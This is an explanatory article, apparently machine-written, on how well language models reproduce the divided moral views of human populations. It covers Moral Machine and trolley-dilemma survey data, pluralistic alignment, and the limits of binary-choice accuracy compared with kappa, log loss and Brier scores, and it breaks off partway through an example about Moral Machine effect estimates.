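# Whether language models can represent the moral views of diverse populations, and what binary-choice accuracy measures

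## Moral judgement data and what it means to represent a population

Many people now ask large language models for moral advice, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. Both uses raise the question of whose moral views the models express. A common test gives a model moral questions with two options and counts how often it picks the same option as a human reference answer. That share is the model's binary-choice accuracy. How to interpret it depends on who gave the reference answers, what they were asked and how much they disagreed.

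The footbridge dilemma, a standard case in moral psychology, divides people almost evenly. A runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people. A man on a bridge above the track can save them by pushing the large person next to him into its path, which will kill that person. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 visitors to a website what the man should do. On average across the countries, 51% chose the push, while 81% chose to flip a switch that sends the wagon onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. The switch got more support than the push in every country, but the level of support varied widely. The Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) reports that 66% of respondents in Vietnam supported the push, compared with 49% in Germany and 32% in China.

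A model could reproduce these responses in several ways. It could give the overall majority answer, "push" (51% to 49%), which would match most Vietnamese respondents but not most German or Chinese ones. It could match the overall proportions by answering "push" in about half of repeated runs. Or it could match each country's proportions, answering "push" two-thirds of the time for Vietnam and one-third of the time for China.

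A model can match a population's overall proportions and still be wrong about the groups within it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Two groups of equal size answer a two-option question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

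### Forced choices: the Moral Machine

The footbridge answers came from a side feature of the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016 to study self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the site's main results, from 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and users clicked on the one they found preferable.

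A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve came in pairs, each pair testing one contrast between the possible victims: men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, humans or pets, more lives or fewer. The software also varied at random whether the car had to swerve, whether one of the groups was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, so the data set averages fewer than two answers per dilemma. The results are therefore statistical estimates of how much each feature affected people's choices and, unlike those of the footbridge study, cannot show how many people agree about a particular case.

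The estimate for a feature is the probability that users spare characters who have it minus the probability that they spare characters who lack it, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age, the estimate was 0.49 in favour of the young. This means that in dilemmas that set young against old, about three-quarters of choices spared the young and about a quarter spared the old. The three strongest of the nine preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

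Awad and colleagues then computed the nine estimates separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and let an algorithm group countries with similar results. Three clusters came out:

- A Western cluster takes in North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries and territories with French influence.

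The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a marked preference for sparing women. Personal traits mattered less than country. Among the 492,921 users who filled in an optional survey, no preference reversed when users were split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

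All these people chose to visit the site, and they did not represent the world's population. Of the users who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The footbridge sample was similar. Of the roughly 20,000 members who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. They also leaned progressive and secular. Reweighting the American answers in the main experiment to match census figures changed little, which is reassuring about the United States, but reweighting cannot correct for the absence of people who never go online. *Small-scale utilitarianism* studied one such group, horticulturalists in Nicaragua, and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several. This suggests that the people missing from web samples are not all more reluctant to accept such a sacrifice than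 the people in them.

A more basic objection is that the Moral Machine offers only two choices. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose which group to save, 87.7% would save women over men. Among those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. When the groups differed by age, about 80% chose equal treatment.

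In a reply published alongside, the Moral Machine team argued that the wording had biased the result, since the word "kill" was in the first two options but not the third. They also reported their own data from sliders that users could set after a session, one for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. 585,531 users moved at least one slider. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age, number of lives or obeying the law. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the social status slider. The sliders started from each user's earlier choices, which may have biased the settings towards those choices, although the pattern held among people who had moved the slider in question.

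The team's defence looks sound for age but weak for sex and status. For those two features, forcing a choice produces a majority that largely disappears once people can decline to discriminate. A model scored against that majority is marked down for giving the answer most people would rather give. The label "equal" is also ambiguous. Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that people can understand equal treatment in different ways, and propose impartiality as the better concept.

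### Questionnaires and forum verdicts

Rating questionnaires avoid the forced choice by asking about general commitments. The best known come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct kinds of concern. The original questionnaire measured five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) revised it with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, the concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that rewards and punishments match what people deserve. *The immorality of too much money*, a study that used the new version in 20 nations, describes it as 36 statements that respondents rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The resulting six scores form a moral profile that shows how much each concern counts for the respondent,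 but not what the respondent would do on the footbridge.

Moral profiles differ within countries as well as between them, so a national average obscures differences between political groups. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put care and especially equality first, while conservatives treat all six concerns as important and score much higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

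Comparing countries is also difficult because the questions may not group together in the same way everywhere. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, notes that the five-part structure of the original questionnaire failed to hold in a study of 27 countries. The revised questionnaire did better across 19 countries, but the researchers acknowledged in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) that its samples included only people educated enough to complete a survey online.

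The long-running World Values Survey interviews samples meant to represent the adults of each participating country, including people who would not visit a website about self-driving cars. Among other things, it asks how far acts such as divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified, on a ten-point scale from "never" to "always". But the questions are short and general, without the detail that makes a dilemma hard.

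Online advice forums offer plenty of detail. On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel from their own lives and strangers comment on who was in the wrong. Researchers like this material because the cases are real and numerous. But the forum takes its official verdict from the most upvoted comment instead of counting opinions, and readers can see earlier comments before they vote. The judges are anonymous volunteers writing mostly in English. Their age, sex and country are usually unknown, so researchers can learn little about who gave which answer.

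### Where a model's moral dispositions come from

A language model's tendency to give one moral verdict over another comes from two stages of training, not from a list someone wrote into it.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection, much of it from the internet. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this objective favours matching the proportions in the text. If writers answer a question one way 60% of the time, the model predicts best by giving that answer a probability of about 60%. These writers are the people who write online, who are not the population of any country.

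The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure does not reward the language model for giving answers in proportion to how many raters prefer them. If slightly more raters like one answer, the model can earn a higher score by giving it nearly every time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that because developers usually pool the ratings, the training may instil a consensus set of values.

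Sorensen and colleagues looked for this effect using questions from a collection built on the World Values Survey. They measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and that of a country's respondents, where 0 means identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 in the base version of Google's Gemma 7B to 0.52 in the fine-tuned version, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. The fine-tuned models also gave a narrower range of answers. These results fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence about the systems of 2026 because they come from multiple-choice surveys and a handful of small models that have long since been replaced.

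### Three kinds of pluralism

If a single answer cannot represent a divided population, we need a different criterion for success. Sorensen and colleagues call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse values and perspectives, and they define three ways of doing so. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these three definitions.

**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the footbridge case, such a model would set out the arguments for and against pushing. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and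 if they include too many, the model will present fringe views as serious contenders. This kind of pluralism also requires a longer answer, so a test that accepts only "push" or "don't push" cannot detect it.

**Steerable pluralism** is the ability to answer faithfully from a given viewpoint, such as a culture, a political outlook or an ethical theory. A model told to reason as someone who thinks it is always wrong to use a person as a mere means should refuse to push every time. Answering as a Chinese respondent is harder, because a third of Chinese respondents chose to push. Broad labels like this encourage stereotyped answers that omit the variation within a group, a loss researchers call flattening.

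**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a population does. In symbols, for a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a group of people $g$, the aim is

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving the answer and $P_H$ is the share of humans in the group who give it. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is a strange thing to want from an adviser, who would tell half the people asking about the footbridge to push and the other half not to. It also reproduces ugly opinions at whatever rate people hold them.

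The three kinds of pluralism can conflict. A distributional model gives a view held by 5% of people in 5% of its answers, whereas an Overton model either includes that view in every answer or leaves it out. As Wu and Bodhwani insist, a claim of success must also specify its human reference, which may be a whole population, particular countries or particular subgroups. They found 29 papers that stated both the kind of pluralism and the reference clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a country or a subgroup.

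### What people think and what is right

All of these data are descriptive, in that they record what people think, or at least what they chose when asked. Whether pushing the man is right is a normative question, and the 51% does not settle it. High binary-choice accuracy is also a descriptive result, since a model can agree with most people on a question that most people get wrong.

The Moral Machine illustrates this distinction. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age, but the website's users strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues argued that officials need not follow public opinion but should know about it, because they will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child. Bigman and Gray argued that if the website had made people choose between black and white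 victims, the results might have shown a racial bias, but no one would take that as a reason to build racist cars.

The descriptive work still involves normative choices. Calling an answer "reasonable" is partly a value judgement, and Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude answers on grounds such as safety, however many people hold them. Developers must also choose which population to match. The choice is obvious for a research tool that simulates German voters, but not for a general chatbot with users in most countries. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question without answering it.

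## What binary-choice accuracy measures

Take one dilemma with two options, A and B, and suppose that a share $p$ of a population chooses A. A model picks an option, and we check it against the choice of one person drawn at random. If the model picks A, it matches that person with probability $p$. If it picks B, the probability is $1-p$. The best single answer is therefore whichever option most people chose, and it matches with probability

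$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

which is the dilemma's consensus level.

A model need not give the same answer every time. If it answers A in a share $q$ of runs, it matches a random person when both choose A or both choose B, and the probability of that is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

Plotted against $q$, this is a straight line, so its highest point lies at one of the ends, where the model always answers A or always answers B. Mixing the answers never helps. A model that reproduces the population's proportions has $q = p$, and its chance of a match is

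$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is also the chance that two people drawn at random agree with each other.

The table compares a majority picker with a faithful sampler on three dilemmas on which people split 95/5, 70/30 and 55/45. The majority picker always gives the more popular answer, and the faithful sampler gives each answer as often as people do.

| Split | Majority picker matches a random person | Faithful sampler matches a random person | Majority picker's gap from the human proportions |
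|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 95% | 90.5% | 5 points |
| 70/30 | 70% | 58% | 30 points |
| 55/45 | 55% | 50.5% | 45 points |
| Mean | 73.3% | 66.3% | 26.7 points |

The majority picker has an individual accuracy of 73.3% and a majority accuracy of 100%, although its answers are on average 26.7 points away from the human proportions. The faithful sampler gives every answer at its true rate, so it has no gap, but its individual accuracy is only 66.3%, and its majority accuracy, with one answer per dilemma, averages 73.3%. The majority picker scores higher on both kinds of accuracy even though it never gives a minority answer. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore tend to select models whose answers don't show how much people disagree.

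A sampler that matches the population's split of answers can predict individual answers less accurately than a model that always gives the majority answer. If a share $c$ of people give the majority answer, the sampler's accuracy is lower by $(1-c)(2c-1)$. This gap is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the split is 75/25.

Some evaluators ask each question many times and score only the model's most frequent answer. A model that samples its answers in proportion to people's responses then also gets a perfect score, since its most frequent answer is the majority's. But so does a model that gives the majority answer in 51% of runs on every item, so the score no longer reflects how closely the model matches the proportions of people who hold each view.

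### How high a score can go

On these three dilemmas, 73.3% is the highest individual accuracy a predictor can reach if it knows only the question. A predictor with more information can do better. On the footbridge dilemma, 66% of Vietnamese, 49% of German and 32% of Chinese respondents chose to push. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, the best single answer, "don't push", is right for 51% of people. A predictor that also knows each person's country can answer "push" for Vietnam and "don't push" for the other two, and is right for about 62%.

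A predictor's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, which is often mistaken for a ceiling. Two random people agree on the three dilemmas 66.3% of the time, and the majority picker beats that by seven points without any special moral insight. This matters for results that place models above humans. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick identify the moral concerns a text expresses, and found that the models typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators (the people who label the data). Models and annotators were all scored against a label inferred from all the annotators together. A model that tracks the consensus will do well on such a test, and some of its lead over individuals may come from that alone.

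In practice nobody knows the true split, because a benchmark usually has only a few human answers per item. The observed majority share is a poor substitute. If a population is evenly divided and five people answer, at least three must be on the same side, and the larger side averages 69% of the answers, which makes the item look much less contested than it is.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) introduces an estimator that corrects for this. It treats the answers to each item as random draws from a population in which an unknown share of people would give each answer. It uses the whole data set to estimate how these shares vary across items, then combines that estimate with each item's answers to infer which shares are plausible for that item. From these it estimates the score of an oracle that knows every share but not the individual answers. In simulations, the estimate came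 within about 1% of the oracle's true score, even with three answers per item.

They applied it to 10,000 pairs of everyday actions, for which crowd workers had chosen the less ethical action. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the library remark was worse. The ceiling was 0.846 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that stays close to accuracy when both options are about equally common. People scored 0.804, and the best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa that later systems have long since overtaken, scored 0.783. That model was 22 points short of a perfect score but only 6 short of the ceiling. On full-length stories from Reddit with five possible verdicts, however, the best model reached 0.305 and the ceiling was 0.707, so the ceiling accounts for less than half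 of the model's shortfall from a perfect score.

Small panels also make majority accuracy less reliable, because the majority of a panel can differ from the majority of the population. With five respondents, this happens about 16% of the time on a 70/30 item and 41% of the time on a 55/45 item. A model that correctly predicted the population majority on all three example dilemmas would score about 81% on average instead of 100%.

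### Easy items and contested items

Suppose a model always picks the majority answer on items where people split 95/5, and guesses at random on items where they split 55/45. On a test with nine 95/5 items for every 55/45 item, its majority accuracy is 95%. If the proportions are reversed, the same model scores 55%.

Benchmark builders decide this mix, often by filtering. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues kept the two kinds of item separate in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 680 ambiguous scenarios, in which neither action was clearly better, such as whether to tell a white lie, and 687 clear ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. For the clear set, three annotators checked each scenario, and the researchers dropped those that the annotators found ambiguous. Most of the 28 models they tested in 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, chose the commonsense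 action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Accuracy can be scored only on the clear scenarios, because the ambiguous ones have no answer key, and that score alone would have made most of these models look well aligned.

Filtering can also make a test easier unintentionally. Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier comparison of models and humans because its strict majority voting kept only the less ambiguous texts, which may remove a lot of data. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) found medium to high disagreement on more than half of 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with the concerns of Moral Foundations Theory. An overall accuracy figure means little unless the evaluator also reports the items' consensus levels or, better, a separate accuracy for each level.

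### People who change their answers

A 55/45 split can arise in two ways. Either 55% of people always choose A and 45% always choose B, or everyone is torn and chooses A 55% of the time. A single survey gives the same result in both cases, but a predictor with enough information about each person could get every answer right in the first case, while no predictor could beat 55% in the second.

Telling the two apart requires asking the same people again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found in a systematic review that researchers who build language data sets seldom do this. Some of the best evidence on moral choices comes from studies of kidney allocation, in which participants decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney.

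In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of their two studies, they showed participants six pairs of patients twice in every session, reordering the patients and their features so that participants would not recognise the pairs. They then counted how often each person gave their own most frequent answer. People did so about 99% of the time on three pairs where over 99% of answers agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time on three contested pairs, where answers split from 53/47 to 72/28.

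The most evenly divided pair is the most informative. Participants split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet the average person gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random with the same slightly uneven odds, that figure would have been around 60%. So most of the disagreement on this pair was between people with fairly settled views. A predictor given only the question could be right about 53% of the time, while one given each person's usual choice could reach about 86%. However, the study was small, with 52 of 82 participants left in the analysis.

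Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the same pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. Participants were less consistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

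*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same group, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range for trolley-type dilemmas from a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

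Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most, while others kept changing the weight they gave to different features from one session to the next. The first pattern might mean that people had worked out what they think, or that they were tired and taking a shortcut. As the researchers acknowledge, a record of choices is not enough to tell which, or to determine whether a model should match the earlier answer or the later one. Models trained on the choices had error rates 5 to 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, depending on the type of model. Part of this gap exists because unstable choices limit how accurate any model can be.

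Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out how to remove this instability from survey data. Let $f$ be the probability that a person gives an answer other than the one they would give most often. Two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is such a slip, so the share of people who contradict themselves on a retest is

$$r = 2f - 2f^2 \quad\text{which gives}\quad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

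If 18% of people change their answer on a retest, $f$ is 10%. The share of people whose usual answer is A is then

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

Unstable answers make a population look more evenly divided than it is. If people give the opposite of their usual answer 10% of the time, an observed split of 70/30 corresponds to a split of 75/25 in their usual answers. This correction assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions.

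### Disagreement as information

The older practice in machine learning was to keep the majority label and treat every other answer as an error. This works for labelling photographs of cats, but on moral questions it discards real differences between people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, which may come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or a question with several correct answers.

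How much of the disagreement is plausible in this sense varies between data sets. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement largely to stable tendencies of particular annotators. The same pairs of people regularly agreed or diverged, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), however, much of the apparent variation was error. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed the labels and explanations. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own work and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. Some variation remained after both checks.

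Difficult wording also contributes to disagreement. Falk and Lapesa found that features of the text, especially its complexity, accounted for about 18% of the variation in disagreement across the tweets and about 10% across a set of Reddit posts. Differences in moral outlook may explain much of the rest, but a split vote on a long and confusing story is weaker evidence of moral disagreement than one on a plain story.

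Classifiers for toxic online comments had reached 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a system ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label against the settled opinions of individual annotators, and it got 0.73. The task had looked nearly solved because the test used a single label for each comment, which left out everyone who disagreed with the majority.

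Average individual accuracy can hide whose choices are predicted badly. On the three example dilemmas, the majority picker correctly predicts every choice of a person who always sides with the majority and none of the choices of a person who never does. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in algorithms designed to predict individual annotators. Across 46 data sets of rated texts and 15 algorithms, predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with others. Predictions were not significantly worse for people who had supplied fewer ratings, so collecting more answers from dissenters may not be enough to fix the problem.

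### Kappa, gaps and proper scoring rules

Four other measures can supplement accuracy. One of them, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each side gave its answers at random but kept its overall rate of each answer. Suppose most people condemn 95 of the 100 acts in a test. A model that condemns everything has a majority accuracy of 95% but a kappa of zero, because it doesn't distinguish the acts most people condemn from the other five.

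Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test based on professional codes of ethics, one label made up 98.2% of the annotators' ratings on a scale for task quality. Kappa was 0.000, even though the two annotators who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time. When the designers of a test shuffle the options so that A and B are correct equally often, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. In either case, a kappa computed from majority labels does not measure how divided people were.

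The absolute gap, $|q-p|$, does take account of it. This gap is the distance between the model's share of A answers and the population's, so it measures distributional alignment directly, but it requires good estimates of both shares. If only five people answer an evenly split item, even a model with exactly the right proportions will show an average gap of 19 percentage points. On the model's side, Wu and Bodhwani warn against equating the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the answers it gives over repeated runs and the percentages it states when asked. As their example of two swapped groups showed, the gap can also be zero for the whole population even when the errors for the groups within it are large.

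Log loss and the Brier score judge the probability that a model gives to each person's actual choice. Log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The Brier score, in its two-option form, is the squared difference between the probability the model gave to A and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if not. Averaged over a population, they come to

$$\text{log loss} = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

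$$\text{Brier} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Both are smallest when $q=p$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is also the sum of the squared gap between $q$ and $p$ and the term $p(1-p)$, which comes from human disagreement and which no model can remove.

The next table scores the three dilemmas again and adds a model that gives both options 50% on every question.

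| Model | Individual accuracy | Mean gap | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority picker | 73.3% | 26.7 points | infinite | 0.267 |
| Faithful model | 66.3% | 0 points | 0.499 | 0.168 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 23.3 points | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The faithful model now comes first on everything except accuracy. The coin toss beats the majority picker on the other three measures, although it contains no moral information. On contested items, a model can get a small gap just by being noncommittal. Anyone who reports these measures should also report the coin toss's scores.

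The majority picker has infinite log loss because it gives some people's answers a probability of zero. For the same reason, Lourie and colleagues could not report a finite log loss for a baseline that put all its probability on one randomly drawn guess. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it barely penalizes a model for ignoring a small minority. On the 95/5 dilemma, a model that gives the minority view a probability of zero scores 0.05, while a perfect model scores 0.0475. Both scores also need probabilities from the model. If an evaluator has only one answer from the model per question and treats it as certain, the Brier score equals the error rate.

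None of these measures distinguishes between two possible meanings of a 50% probability for A. The model may be predicting that people are evenly split, or that they agree, with A and B equally likely to be their choice. Lourie and colleagues separated these cases by having the model output a range of possible population shares instead of a single figure. A narrow range around 50% indicates a confident prediction that people are divided, while a wide range indicates uncertainty about their views.

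The same confusion affects calibration, the common check on whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. If a model gave the majority option 95%, 70% and 55% on the three dilemmas, it would be right every time against majority labels, with an average confidence of 73.3%. It would look badly underconfident even though its probabilities exactly matched the split in people's answers. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) advises against using this check on questions that divide people.

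### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice records the same answer from someone who would push the man without hesitation and someone who barely favors pushing him. Higher accuracy on such choices therefore doesn't show that a model captures how strongly people hold their views. Slow responses and changed answers on a retest give some hint of that strength, but few benchmarks record either.

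Binary choices also don't record when people are undecided. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found participants who wanted more information before making a firm judgement and said it might change their minds. If such people have to choose, they may fill in the missing facts differently on different days. Other participants changed their opinion when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Two, for instance, revised their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter.

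The data also don't include participants' reasons. One participant may choose a patient because she has children, and another may choose the same patient because she would live longer. These participants would disagree about a pair in which the childless patient would live longer. A model can also match both participants' choices based on a consideration that mattered to neither of them.

Finally, many people want an answer that a binary question doesn't offer, as when Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat men and women equally. In the Reddit stories about everyday quarrels that Lourie and colleagues collected, about 16% of individual judgements were that everyone was in the wrong, that nobody was, or that more information was needed. A question that asked only whether the story's author or the other person was at fault could not have recorded these answers.

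### Where accuracy is the right measure

Gordon and colleagues make the best argument for judging single answers. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if a model predicts the spread of opinion about it perfectly. That decision should be judged by how many people would agree with it, which is what individual accuracy measures. The argument is convincing for content moderation and for any other system that has to act. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives moral advice, because the chatbot can tell the user that people disagree and why.

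Accuracy is also easy to measure. It needs one answer per question and no access to the model's internal probabilities, which Scherrer and colleagues could not get for GPT-4 or Claude in 2023 and had to estimate by repeated sampling. Majority accuracy needs only one reference label per item. Because the result is a percentage, researchers can compare models from different companies and years, provided that the items and the wording stay the same. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms because some models changed their answer with the wording.

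Most of the objections matter less on items where people largely agree. On a 95/5 item, the majority picker is only 5 points from the human proportions, and the faithful sampler matches a random person almost as often as the majority picker does. A small panel will almost always find the true majority, and the kidney studies suggest that people will give the same answer next week. If a model picks the 5% side, and still does when the evaluator rewords the question, that is good evidence that it disagrees with nearly everyone. A model that picks the minority side of a 55/45 item would still agree with almost half the population.

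## Whether one moral profile can stand for a divided population

Imagine that 60% of a population says yes to a certain kind of moral question 90% of the time, while the other 40% says yes 10% of the time. The pooled rate of yes answers is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The pooled rate is 32 percentage points too low for the larger group and 48 too high for the smaller one. A model that always says yes, which is the best single answer, agrees with the larger group 90% of the time and with the smaller group 10% of the time. Its individual accuracy of 58% doesn't show how rarely it agrees with the smaller group.

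Sampling answers at the pooled rate doesn't reproduce the differences between the groups. Suppose that within each group, people's answers to two questions of this kind are independent. Then 18% of people answer yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers yes to each independently with probability 58% gives one yes and one no 49% of the time. It matches the proportions on each question, but its answers look like those of a population without firm leanings, when most of the real people lean firmly one way or the other.

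The pooled answer also depends on who is in the sample. If the first group made up 40% of respondents instead of 60%, the pooled rate would be 42% and the majority answer would be no, even with no change in anyone's views. The majority answer on a website like the Moral Machine, whose visitors were mostly young, male and educated, could therefore be the opposite of the wider population's.

### A majority that goes in a circle

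A moral profile is often a ranking. Suppose a population has three equal-sized groups that rank three moral considerations as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty |
| 2 | Fairness | Loyalty | Care |
| 3 | Loyalty | Care | Fairness |

Two-thirds of people put care above fairness (groups 1 and 3), two-thirds put fairness above loyalty (groups 1 and 2), and two-thirds put loyalty above care (groups 2 and 3). Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

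Any single ranking of the three considerations therefore contradicts two-thirds of the population on at least one pair. The ranking "care, fairness, loyalty" matches the majority on the first two comparisons but not the third, so its majority accuracy is two out of three, the highest any ranking can reach. To match the majority on all three pairs, a model would need circular preferences. It would then fail a transitivity test, which checks whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, even though every person in the population would pass.

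Holding the votes one after another doesn't solve the problem. If people first choose between care and fairness, care wins, and then loses to loyalty. If they start with fairness and loyalty, care wins in the end. Whichever consideration is left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. The cycle persists even if the groups are unequal in size, as long as each has less than half the population.

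### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one ranking for the group. It asks four things of such a rule:

- It must return a consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B.
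- The group's ordering of A and B must depend only on how people order A and B, and not on where they place some third option.
- No single person's ranking may always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair breaks the first, as the example shows. Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters, breaks the third.

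*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Each option gets one point for every option ranked below it, so with one voter on each side, x beats y by six points to five. If u and v, which had no chance of winning, are removed, y beats x by three points to two, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. The ranking of two moral considerations could likewise depend on which others a researcher listed.

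Arrow proved that every rule for combining individual rankings fails for some possible set of rankings. Some writers conclude that no population has a collective moral view, but this doesn't follow, because a particular population may not hold one of those sets of rankings. For example, majority preferences don't form a cycle if people differ only in where they stand on a single scale, say from strict to lenient, and like options less the further they are from their own position. The theorem also doesn't apply to a question with only two options, since majority rule meets all the conditions there. It therefore doesn't affect a benchmark item taken alone, but it can affect a profile built from many items that compare the same considerations.

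The theorem also assumes that people's rankings are the only information available. If it made sense to measure how strongly each person felt and to compare those strengths between people, adding them up would give a consistent ranking. The theorem applies only to attempts to combine everyone's rankings into one. Reporting that a third of people hold each of the three rankings violates none of Arrow's conditions, because it doesn't merge them.

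### When the average and the majority disagree

The nine Moral Machine estimates come from conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in many features at once. Each estimate is called an average marginal component effect. For age, it is the gap between how often users spared the young and how often they spared the old. A positive effect does not imply that most people prefer to spare the young.

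Suppose every dilemma is a choice between sparing one young person and sparing one old person, and each crosses the road legally half the time. Forty percent of users care most about age and always spare the young person. The other 60% care most about the law and spare whoever is crossing legally. When both or neither are crossing legally, this group mildly prefers to spare the old person.

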